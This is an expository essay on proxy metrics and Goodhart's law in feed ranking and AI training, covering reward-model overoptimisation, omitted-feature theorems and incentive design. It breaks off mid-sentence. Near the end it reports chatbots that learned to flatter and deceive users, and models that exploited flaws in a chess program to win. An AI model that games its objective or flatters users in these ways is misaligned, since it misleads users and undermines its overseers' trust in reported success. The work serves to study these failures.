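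Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimates who would qualify, and does not show how much anyone's health would improve. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that predicted risk more fairly and accurately. It also says they cautioned that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Other tools that predict cost could have the same fault, but the size of the effect would depend on how unequal access to care is among their patients.

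Designers can compare possible targets on a small sample before they build the whole system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes doing this with 1,024 patients (3% of the available data), with equal numbers of Black and white patients. It compares total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as targets, and reports that the sample was large enough to find the least biased one.

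The programmes aim to help the patients who will benefit most, and their designers assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. The number of chronic conditions measures need better than cost does, but using it as the target doesn't test that assumption, and some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments. To test the assumption, a health system would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme.

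### Measures offered in place of engagement

Much of what outsiders know about ranking feeds by measures other than engagement comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). For the paper, eighteen people, most with experience at a large platform, spent a day comparing what they knew, and the organisers then gathered public evidence for each claim. Some of this evidence comes from leaked company documents. Many of the participants' own reports don't name a platform, so outsiders cannot check them.

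| Measure | What it captures | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about a post | A user's judgment of that post | Interrupts people, so answers are few | Depends on the wording and on who replies |
| Predicted survey answer | An estimate of that judgment for any user and post | Needs enough answers about each kind of post | Works better for some topics and users than others |
| Quality label | Whether a post meets a set standard, whoever reads it | Paid raters, or models trained on their labels | Reflects the standards of whoever wrote the rules |
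| Long-term retention | Whether people choose to keep coming back | Months of waiting | Counts habit as benefit and ignores non-users |
| Well-being scale | How people feel their lives are going | Very large samples | Depends on mood and how people use the scale |

Surveys about single posts can separate what people value from what they react to. Platforms show these surveys to random samples of users, so the heaviest users don't dominate the results as they do with likes and comments. But people give noticeably different answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" They also rarely give less than 4 on a five-point scale, which is why one YouTube survey offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

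This sensitivity to wording lets a company look for a question that people will answer the way it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the agreement between the survey and those measures was not independent evidence that either was accurate.

Few users answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A correlation that low is poor for judging a single post, but the predictions can still improve a feed. Suppose the software keeps the tenth of posts with the highest predictions, and both predictions and answers follow a bell curve. Users would rate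 the chosen posts about 0.35 standard deviations above the average candidate, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Quality labels apply a standard that does not depend on the reader. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. The labels can carry their makers' prejudices into the feed. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to detect toxic comments can make errors biased by race and gender. A platform can also measure how varied a post's supporters are. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with support from across the political spectrum tended to be more respectful than those with support from one side.

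Two experiments with quality labels suggest that short tests can lead companies to reject changes that increase use in the long run. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was above that of the comparison group. Companies usually run launch tests for one or two weeks, so a company that relied on time spent or activity alone would probably have made the wrong choice both times.

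Retention would have given the right answer in these cases, but only slowly. It is also closer to engagement than it sounds. Several platforms have kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and were more likely to leave. This makes retention attractive to companies, but someone who opens an app every morning out of habit counts the same as someone who is glad to have it.

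Pinterest, a site where people collect images called pins, has tried to find early signs of retention that its ranking models can learn from. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had visited on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to visit on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who would do so from what each person did on a single day. When it compared one person who became a regular visitor with one who did not, the model correctly identified the regular visitor 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

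Clicking on many pins changed from a good sign to a bad one once the researchers controlled for how many pins each person had seen. Saving pins and following a trail of related pins were good signs with or without this adjustment. Pinterest therefore rewarded recommendations that led to later saves, downloads or screenshots, or that drew people into new interests. It penalised recommendations that people opened and abandoned almost at once.

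The penalty shows that an improved average can hide a decline among some users. Pinterest first counted any pin abandoned within one second, and the overall results improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less. The company then cut the limit to half a second for those users and ran the test for another month. This time, visits with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%, while people hid and reported fewer pins. The number of people visiting each day or week did not fall in either group.

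The effects on return visits are real, but they are weak evidence that users were better off. A visit could count as "successful" with as little as one search or one enlarged image. Wang and colleagues also found that people came back sooner after longer visits, but acknowledge that this does not show cause, since keen users would do both. They set the weights so that immediate engagement would not fall, which rules out any feed that serves people better by holding their attention less. They did not ask users in the experiments whether they were glad they had stayed longer.

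Well-being scales measure this more directly, but a feed is only a small part of anyone's life. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically shift scores on these scales by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual statistical conventions, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for one of 0.01.

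Facebook did run a survey on this scale in 2018, questioning 100,000 people about its move to "meaningful social interactions", the measure it had adopted as a proxy for well-being. Reported general well-being did not differ between people with the new ranking and those kept on the old one for six months. If the groups were of equal size, the survey could have detected an average effect of about 0.02, so any benefit was very small or confined to a few people. In a separate test, the share reporting the highest satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5%.

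Narrow questions work better than broad ones about well-being. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it hard to raise their general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but had no effect on well-being scores. Meta has also asked users whether they experienced bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week. These surveys can find harm that automated detectors miss, because whether a message is harassment may depend on who sent it.

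A company can use different measures for different decisions. Predicted survey answers and quality labels are available quickly enough to use in the ranking formula. Actual survey answers can help decide whether to launch a change. Retention and well-being suit comparisons that keep some users on the old version for six months or more. The company can then use these slow measures to check whether relying on the fast ones is producing the results it wants.

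### Paying for harm or limiting it

Suppose a platform has measured both engagement and harm, and has to choose between two ranking policies. Policy A produces 100 units of engagement and 1 unit of harm, while policy B produces 130 and 3. The platform can subtract a price for each unit of harm, which gives a weighted sum, or set a limit that no policy may exceed, which is a constraint. Writing $E$ for engagement, $H$ for harm, $\lambda$ for the price and $c$ for the limit, the two forms are:

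$$\max_x \; E(x)-\lambda H(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_x \; E(x)\ \text{ subject to }\ H(x)\le c$$

| | Engagement | Harm | Score at 10 points per unit of harm | Allowed with harm capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 1 | 90 | Yes |
| Policy B | 130 | 3 | **100** | No |

B wins under the weighted sum, but only A is allowed under the cap. Raising the weight on harm above 15 would also make A win, because B's extra 30 units of engagement come with 2 extra units of harm. But if staff later find a policy with 200 units of engagement and 5 of harm, it will beat A at any weight below 25. Under a weighted sum, enough engagement can outweigh any amount of harm, and a system that searches widely is more likely to find a policy where it does. The cap rejects the new policy however engaging it is.

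A cap has the opposite weakness, because harm below the limit doesn't lower a policy's score. A policy with 101 units of engagement and 2 of harm would beat A, doubling the harm for one extra unit of engagement. With a penalty of 10 points per unit of harm, it would lose to A by 81 to 90. Designers can combine the two by penalising all harm and limiting the total. X's ranking works roughly like this, since enough predicted likes can make up for a predicted report but not for breaking the platform's rules.

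Weights suit cases where a gain in one thing can make up for a loss in another, preferably for the same person, as when a driver accepts a slightly longer drive in exchange for a lower toll. Constraints suit legal duties, rights and severe or irreversible harms, especially when one person would gain and another would suffer. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) argues that a helpful answer from a chatbot does not make a breach of somebody's privacy acceptable, so no helpfulness score should be able to outweigh such a breach.

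Setting a constraint still requires deciding how much harm is too much. A platform that allowed no risk of a bullying comment would have to remove comments. A cap of 2 means giving up B's extra 30 units of engagement to avoid 2 units of harm, and the people who set it should be able to defend that choice. They also need to decide whose harm to count. A cap on the average can leave a few people badly affected, so YouTube researchers described a way to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who see most of it.

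When the harm from a recommendation is uncertain, the limit can apply to the risk of harm. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) considers software that suggests places to visit. Under one rule, the software suggests a restaurant across town only if the visit has a high enough chance of being worth the journey. If no place qualifies, it makes no suggestion. Another rule limits the user's expected regret at missing something better.

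A construct can easily change when it is turned into a formula, as the regret rule shows. Uğurel and Yabe want to know whether a suggestion is nearly as good as what the user would have found alone, but their formula compares it with the best of all available places. A user who knows only two poor cafés could miss a good suggestion because there is a better restaurant they would never have found. They tested their rules on simulated travellers, partly because nobody can observe what a real person would have done without the suggestion.

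### When the right objective depends on the situation

Using a fixed set of weights means assuming that the same trade-offs are right for everyone, all the time. Zhou and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails for AI systems that handle open-ended requests. They want the system to work out which objectives apply in each situation, and which of them are constraints, before it looks for the best action. Its options should also include asking a question, admitting uncertainty, passing the matter to a person or doing nothing.

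They consider a single score good enough for a task if it meets three requirements. It ranks the options much as responsible people would, the option it puts first rarely breaks a constraint, and both remain true reasonably well under unusual or hostile conditions. Passing a set of tests may be a good enough score for computer code. For a feed, a company could compare the score's ranking with users' considered judgments, separately for sport, politics and health, and repeat the comparison during an election. The definition leaves open how much agreement is enough, so somebody still has to choose the thresholds.

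Zhou and colleagues also prove that changing the weights cannot fix a score that lacks information about the situation. Suppose a feed ranks a dieting video and a cookery video for two users, one of whom is recovering from an eating disorder. Each video has the same predicted engagement and quality for both users. The cookery video should come first for the user in recovery, and the dieting video for the other. Any weighted sum of engagement and quality gives both users the same order, so it must be wrong for one of them.

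The proof is limited in scope, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because a weighted sum can produce the right order for both if the designer adds the user's condition to the formula. The difficulty is then getting that information. Stray and colleagues (2022) point out that privacy is a reason for platforms not to infer users' illnesses, even when doing so might help the users. A feed can avoid guessing by letting people say what they don't want to see, but this protects only those who use the setting.

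The subject of a post is less private, and platforms already adjust for it. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. Two other platforms told the workshop that they also rank political and health content differently from other content. Several participants had found that engaging posts on these subjects were especially likely to be low quality, which supports using different weights for these subjects.

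Each new context also needs a measure of what belongs to it. A platform with separate rules for political posts has to decide whether a joke about a minister or a complaint about hospital waiting times is political, and train software to recognise the difference. That classification has to be tested for validity like any other measure, and publishers who do better under the ordinary rules will have a reason to disguise their political posts.

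## Predicting whether a measure will survive optimisation

Designers cannot observe before launch how a measure will hold up when a system optimises it, but they can often work out how it would fail. This depends largely on the kind of error in the measure, what the measure leaves out and how widely the system searches for ways to raise it.

### Four ways a proxy breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four kinds of failure: regressional (selection on error), extremal (extreme cases), causal (mistakes about causes) and adversarial (deliberate gaming).

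Selection on error happens with any imperfect proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people have an advantage, but the tallest person is probably not the best player. An education authority might likewise give a prize to the ten schools, out of 1,000, whose test scores rose most in a year. Some of the winners taught better, some had an unusually able year group, and probably most had a bit of both. The warning sign is that the winners' scores drop when they are measured again. A repeat measurement only exposes errors that change, though, and a school that coaches its pupils for the test every year will keep doing well.

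A proxy can also fail in extreme cases, because its relationship to the goal may hold only in the ordinary range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their makers planned for. In a social system, the designer may have fitted too simple a formula. Suppose that reading news for $t$ minutes a day gives someone a benefit of $t - t^2/60$. Among people who read for up to ten minutes, the benefit rises almost in a straight line, so minutes look like an excellent proxy. A system that maximises minutes will take readers past 30, where the benefit peaks, and on to 60, where it is back to zero. The warning sign is that the best-scoring options lie outside the range in which anyone has compared the proxy with the goal.

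A designer can mistake a correlation between the proxy and the goal for a causal link, in which case raising the proxy does not raise the goal. People who often comment on their friends' posts may be less lonely because they have more friends. If so, a feed that prompts people to comment will produce more comments without making them less lonely. A designer should worry if people who score higher on the proxy do better on the goal, but an experiment that raises scores does not improve the goal.

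Acting on a relationship can also break it, even if the designer understood it correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. Enough windmills in one place will slow the wind and make the model inaccurate. Similarly, a navigation app that sends every driver down an empty street will fill it with traffic.

Deliberate gaming requires other people with their own aims. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant say may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The reward created the motive there, but spammers already have a motive and only need to learn what a feed promotes. One warning sign of gaming is that scores rise fastest among those who profit from them, while a second measure that nobody has reason to target stays flat. Another is behaviour that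 would make no sense without the measure, such as posts that beg for replies.

These failures often occur together, but they need different responses. More accurate measurement reduces selection on error but does little about gaming. Keeping the formula secret may slow gaming, but it won't help if the formula is wrong for extreme cases.

### How much of a high score is error

The gap that selection on error produces is easy to calculate in a simple case. Each option has a goal value $G$, an error $\xi$ and a proxy score $M = G + \xi$. $G$ and $\xi$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system scores 1,000 such options and picks the one with the highest $M$.

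The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The proxy adds two independent quantities, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, and the winning score averages $3.24 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 4.6. To find how much of that is real, we can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for this situation. With averages of zero it becomes:

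$$E[G \mid M=m]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,m$$

The goal and the error have equal variance here, so half of the winner's proxy score of about 4.6 comes from the goal, which makes its true value about 2.3. If the error had three times the variance of the goal, only a quarter of the score would come from the goal.

The chosen option is worth less than its score suggests, but the search was still worthwhile. An option picked at random is worth 0 on average, and a system that could measure the goal directly would have reached only 3.24. A wider search would also help, since the highest-scoring of 10,000 options is worth about 2.7. With errors like these, optimising harder brings diminishing gains but never does damage.

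### When a few huge errors take over

The result changes if errors are occasionally enormous. A normal distribution is light-tailed, meaning that large values quickly become very rare. A value more than six standard deviations above average is over a million times rarer than one more than three above. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values become rare much more slowly, and doubling the size of an error might make it only four times rarer.

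The options are the same as before, but a fault now adds between 20 and 1,000 points to one score in every thousand, regardless of how good the option is. A ring of fake accounts might inflate a post's score this way. The table shows the average result of picking the top scorer.

| Options compared | Proxy score, normal errors | Goal value, normal errors | Goal value, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
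| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A set of 100 options usually contains no faulty score, so the search works almost as well as before. A set of 10,000 contains about ten, and the search picks the option with the largest fault, whose goal value is no better than a random option's. Testing the system on 100 options would usually not reveal this problem.

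Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a proxy's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score required for selection eventually brings the average goal value of the selected options back to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, that average keeps growing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the goal's tail matters too. When a few options are vastly better than the rest and the error has a comparatively light tail, the proxy becomes more reliable among the top scorers.

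When a measure's errors are independent of the goal, selecting on the measure may do no better than choosing at random, but it cannot do worse on average. It can do worse only if the errors are larger for options that serve the goal less well. This is quite plausible on a social feed, where a false story about a miracle cure may spread because its claims are so extravagant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are most common among the worst options. In this case, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

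Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, examine how much such dependence matters. With normal distributions it matters little. As long as the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers approaches zero. They call this case benign. A designer who sees the correlation weaken near the top therefore needs to check whether the goal is still rising before concluding that optimisation has become harmful.

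They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low goal values, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Their formulas imply that, once selection is very strict, choosing a tenth as many options reduces the goal value to about a tenth of what it was.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide to how strictly a system can safely select options when the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law. If $\rho$ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal, the system should not keep a smaller fraction of options than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$. With a correlation of 0.9, it should keep at least about the top half, and with 0.99, at least about the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no measure of a social goal is likely to reach. The guide is far too cautious in some cases. In one of their examples,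 where the goal also had a heavy tail, harm began only when the system kept about one option in four million.

They also simulated a recommender system that suggests an item, asks whether the user would like more or less of some quality, and adjusts. The simulated users come to want whatever they have already seen, and the measure used to choose between versions of the system underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. But the version that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of 986, while the highest goal value available was 56,539.

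El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not claim that this is compelling evidence about real systems. Their formula for satisfaction also awards 100,000 points for a single perfect suggestion, more than any version earned in all 100 rounds, so a tiny miss loses many points and the formula helps to produce heavy tails. Still, the example shows that an overall correlation gives little information about the option a system will choose.

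In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from this work that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because designers cannot write the goal as a formula and so cannot calculate how far the proxy departs from it or how heavy the tail of the error is. They therefore want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They also consider the harmful case a plausible default, because the proxy omits many things and the error can grow along any of them.

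The first part of this argument is more convincing than the second. The theorems cover particular distributions, and not knowing which distribution applies is not evidence that it is a damaging one. Designers can also learn something about the tail by having people judge the highest-scoring options.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions from two openly available reward models, which predict how much people would like a chatbot's answer and so can serve as the chatbot's training objective. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot replies were close to normally distributed, as were the other model's scores for random text. The first model's scores for random text were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, and Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on the goal.

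### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

A proxy with no random error can still fail because it covers only part of the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world is a list of features, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, and people want more of each. The goal $U(s)$ depends on all $L$ features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A resource constraint, $C(s)\le 0$, limits which combinations of features are possible, and each feature has a minimum value.

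Their theorem is that if a system maximises the proxy and settles in some state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Suppose the proxy ignores variety, and a feed has settled with some variety left. Removing a little more variety would free some of the user's attention, which the system could use for something the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the system could not have reached the maximum. The same reasoning applies until no variety remains.

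Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed that has four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and variety are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose the sum of revenue and quality as their proxy. The table adds numbers to this example, assuming that no feature can fall below zero and that the feed starts out strong on variety and well-being, as a chronological feed might.

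| Revenue and quality (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the goal rise together, because the starting feed underused revenue and quality. The goal peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting value, while the proxy keeps rising. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by about 0.1 and lowering the goal by almost 2. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, optimisation eventually left people worse off than at the start, whichever two features the proxy included.

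Optimising a proxy can drive a feature to its minimum without doing harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which two features $x$ and $y$ can add up to no more than 5, the goal is $x+2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Maximising the proxy puts the whole budget into $y$, which also maximises the goal. Predicting harm therefore requires a further condition, beyond knowing that a feature will be driven to its minimum.

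Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is compactness. For any level of goal value, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that if one feature keeps getting worse, gains in others cannot make up for it indefinitely. They prove that the condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can push the goal's value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

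### When leaving something out does harm

Neth, a philosopher, thinks this condition does not identify the right cases. His main example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The goal is $x+y$, neither feature can go below zero, and the cost limit is:

$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

The best feasible state divides resources equally. $2^x$ and $2^y$ are then both 10, so $x$ and $y$ are both about 3.32 and the goal value is about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximising it drives $y$ to zero, where $2^y$ is still 1. That leaves 19 for $2^x$, so $x$ and the goal value are both about 4.25.

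Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting state. Optimising the proxy loses 1.75 from the state (3, 3), which is worth 6, but gains 0.25 from (2, 2), which is worth 4. The cost limit, goal and proxy are the same in both cases, and compactness holds in both.

Neth's first objection is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows there would be a loss if the floor were low enough, but the actual floor may be high enough to prevent one. In the example, optimising for happiness can only take resources from beauty until beauty reaches zero. The condition is therefore too weak to predict that optimisation will do harm.

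He also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any goal whose value has a lower limit. Suppose we convert every goal value in the example to a scale from 0 to 1, keeping the states in the same order. Every affordable state now scores at least 0, including states with arbitrarily negative features, which only the floors rule out. The set is therefore unbounded and not compact. But the balanced state is still the best, and maximising $x$ still misses it, so the proxy fails as before.

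Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that is best for the goal, at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy cannot reach the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

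Minimal Balance holds from both starting points in the example, because the best state contains some beauty. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but fails from (2, 2), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. The two conditions therefore distinguish a missed opportunity from an actual loss, which compactness does not.

Actual Balance is close to the conclusion Neth wants to prove. Given that optimisation drives an omitted feature to its minimum, saying that every state with the feature at its minimum is worse than today is nearly the same as saying that optimisation makes things worse. The condition is useful because people can judge whether it holds without measuring the goal. They only need to say which of two states is better, not by how much. For example, a university department that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish could ask whether producing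 only trivial papers, however many there were, would be better than what it produces now. If not, it has good reason not to maximise the count.

### Why strong rewards drain effort from other work

Economists found a similar problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher who might receive a bonus for pupils' test scores but is also supposed to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

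In a simple version, the teacher spends $t_1$ hours on material for the test and $t_2$ hours on everything else. The pay is a fixed wage $w$ plus a bonus $b$ for each hour's worth of improvement in scores, and the teacher finds an hour of one task as tiring as an hour of the other. The teacher's benefit is then:

$$w+b\,t_1-C(t_1+t_2)$$

Here $C$ is the cost to the teacher of the total hours worked. With no bonus, the teacher has no financial reason to prefer one task and may be willing to divide the time as the school asks. With any bonus above zero, moving an hour from $t_2$ to $t_1$ raises pay by $b$ and leaves $C$ unchanged, so a teacher who cared only about pay would move every hour.

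An employer that needs both tasks done may therefore do better to pay a flat wage, even though it could measure one of them accurately. Holmström and Milgrom also show why dividing tasks into separate jobs can help. Someone whose work is all measurable can have a strong bonus without neglecting anything, while a colleague on a fixed wage does the work that is hard to measure.

The result depends on the tasks competing for the same time. If curious pupils also learn the test material faster, the bonus gives the teacher a reason to encourage curiosity. Most teachers also care about their pupils, so a modest bonus will shift only some of their hours to test preparation. Software doesn't care about unrewarded work, so a ranking system preserves a feature missing from its objective only if that feature happens to help with something the objective includes, or if a constraint protects it.

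### What happened when researchers measured the curve

Researchers can plot the goal against the amount of optimisation only if they can measure the goal, which designers usually cannot do. In 2022, Gao and colleagues got round this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treating its scores as the goal. They used it to label the better answer in each of many pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies.

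The researchers optimised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself so that its answers score higher. With both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score fitted this formula:

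$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the language model would ordinarily write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning had a slightly different shape.

Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of a test with up to 60,000. This qualifies Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Researchers can use mild optimisation to predict where strong optimisation will fail, at least when they can measure the goal along the way and nothing abrupt happens beyond the tested range.

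Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but did not exploit the proxy's mistakes any more.

The fall in the gold score also shows that selection on normal, independent error was not the only problem, because the score would otherwise have kept rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another kind of failure occurred. Kwa and colleagues later found light tails in two reward models, which makes heavy tails a less obvious explanation, but these were not the models Gao and colleagues tested.

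These experiments used older models from the GPT-3 family and a judge that was itself a model. The exact curves may not apply to current systems, and a feed's users, unlike a fixed judge, can change their tastes. Later work has found related failures in more realistic settings. Neth cites research in which chatbots trained on user feedback learned to flatter and deceive people because users rewarded it. Maier and colleagues describe an experiment in which newer models, told to beat a chess program, often exploited flaws in the game's software once they judged that they could not win fairly. Neither example provides a measured curve like Gao and colleagues', but both show optimisation producing success by means the designers had not wanted.

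### Questions to answer before launch

A designer can look for most of these failures while a system is still being tested, mainly by examining the options the system would choose, because average options reveal little about these failures.

| Question | How to find out | Reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| How strictly will the system select? | Divide the number of options it will use by the number it will score | Nobody has tested the proxy at that level |
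| Is the goal still rising near the top? | Have people judge options from the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% without seeing the scores | Their judgments level off or get worse |
| How large do errors become? | Compare scores with those judgments | A few errors dwarf all the others |
| Does raising the proxy raise the goal? | Raise it for a random group and measure the goal separately | Only the proxy moves |
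| What does the proxy omit? | Ask whether any achievable outcome with each omitted feature at its floor would beat the present | For some feature, the answer is no |
| Who gains from a high score? | Pay a few people to raise scores by any legal means | They succeed without helping anyone |

A check that finds no faults can still miss a fault rate high enough to matter. If judges check 1,000 randomly chosen posts and find no serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. In the earlier example, a rate of 1 in 1,000 eliminated most of the gain from comparing 1,000 options. Checking the highest-scoring posts is more efficient because large errors are concentrated there, but a trial with thousands of posts is unlikely to include the worst errors among hundreds of millions.

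The theorems about omitted features describe where optimisation ends up but not how long it takes, so they cannot show whether harm will arrive in a week or in twenty years. Neth points out that they also assume the system causes every change. A real platform has competitors, and events outside its control may protect an omitted feature or damage it further. That makes it hard to tell whether the proxy caused a fall in the goal, which can make simple remedies such as stopping early or changing the proxy harder to time.

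The models also assume a goal that already specifies the trade-offs between features. The people a feed affects often disagree about those trade-offs, and a proxy that fails by one group's standards may work well by another's.

The calculations about error treat the options as fixed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that tests on past data have the same limitation, because a system changes its surroundings once people start to use it. The judges in a trial can only assess posts that people wrote under the old formula, and authors will adapt to the new one.

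## Learning the objective from people's choices and judgments

Researchers have looked for ways to infer the objective from what people choose and say, because a designer cannot choose a sensible weight for something that does not exist yet. Suppose a video feed has carried only genuine footage, and realistic AI-generated videos of real people begin to appear. The system has to choose between a genuine clip that one viewer would watch for three minutes and a fabricated one that they would watch for five. Ranking by watch time puts the fabricated clip first. Each way of learning the objective handles this choice differently.

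### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Reward models, which predict people's ratings, usually learn from comparisons, because people tend to be inconsistent when they give marks out of ten. Developers show people two outputs, such as posts or chatbot replies, and ask which is better. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each output a score $r$ and assumes that:

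$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. If $A$ scores one point higher, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, they choose it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Because the model works from features of the outputs, it can score outputs that nobody has compared, and a feed can rank posts by these scores.

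The learned score is still a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it reduces many people's values, which vary with the situation, to a single number. Optimisation then favours whatever tended to win the raters' approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting.

In the video feed, the reward model has learned only from comparisons of genuine clips. It will score the fabricated clip by its resemblance to them, perhaps highly because the picture is sharp and the speaker is famous. The company cannot tell from the score that it is a guess. It can collect comparisons that include fabricated clips, but it would have to tell viewers which clips are fabricated, because otherwise those who believe the footage will judge it as real.

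### Treating the written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from an objective that a designer has already written. The designer usually has particular situations in mind and checks that the objective works in those. The system should therefore treat the written objective as evidence about the designer's goal in those situations, and stay unsure about the goal in others.

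The system considers many possible goals $r^*$. For each one, it works out how well the written objective $\tilde r$ would have served that goal in the original situations, and calls the result $V(\tilde r,r^*)$. It then assumes that designers are more likely to write formulas that serve their goal well, and applies Bayes' rule:

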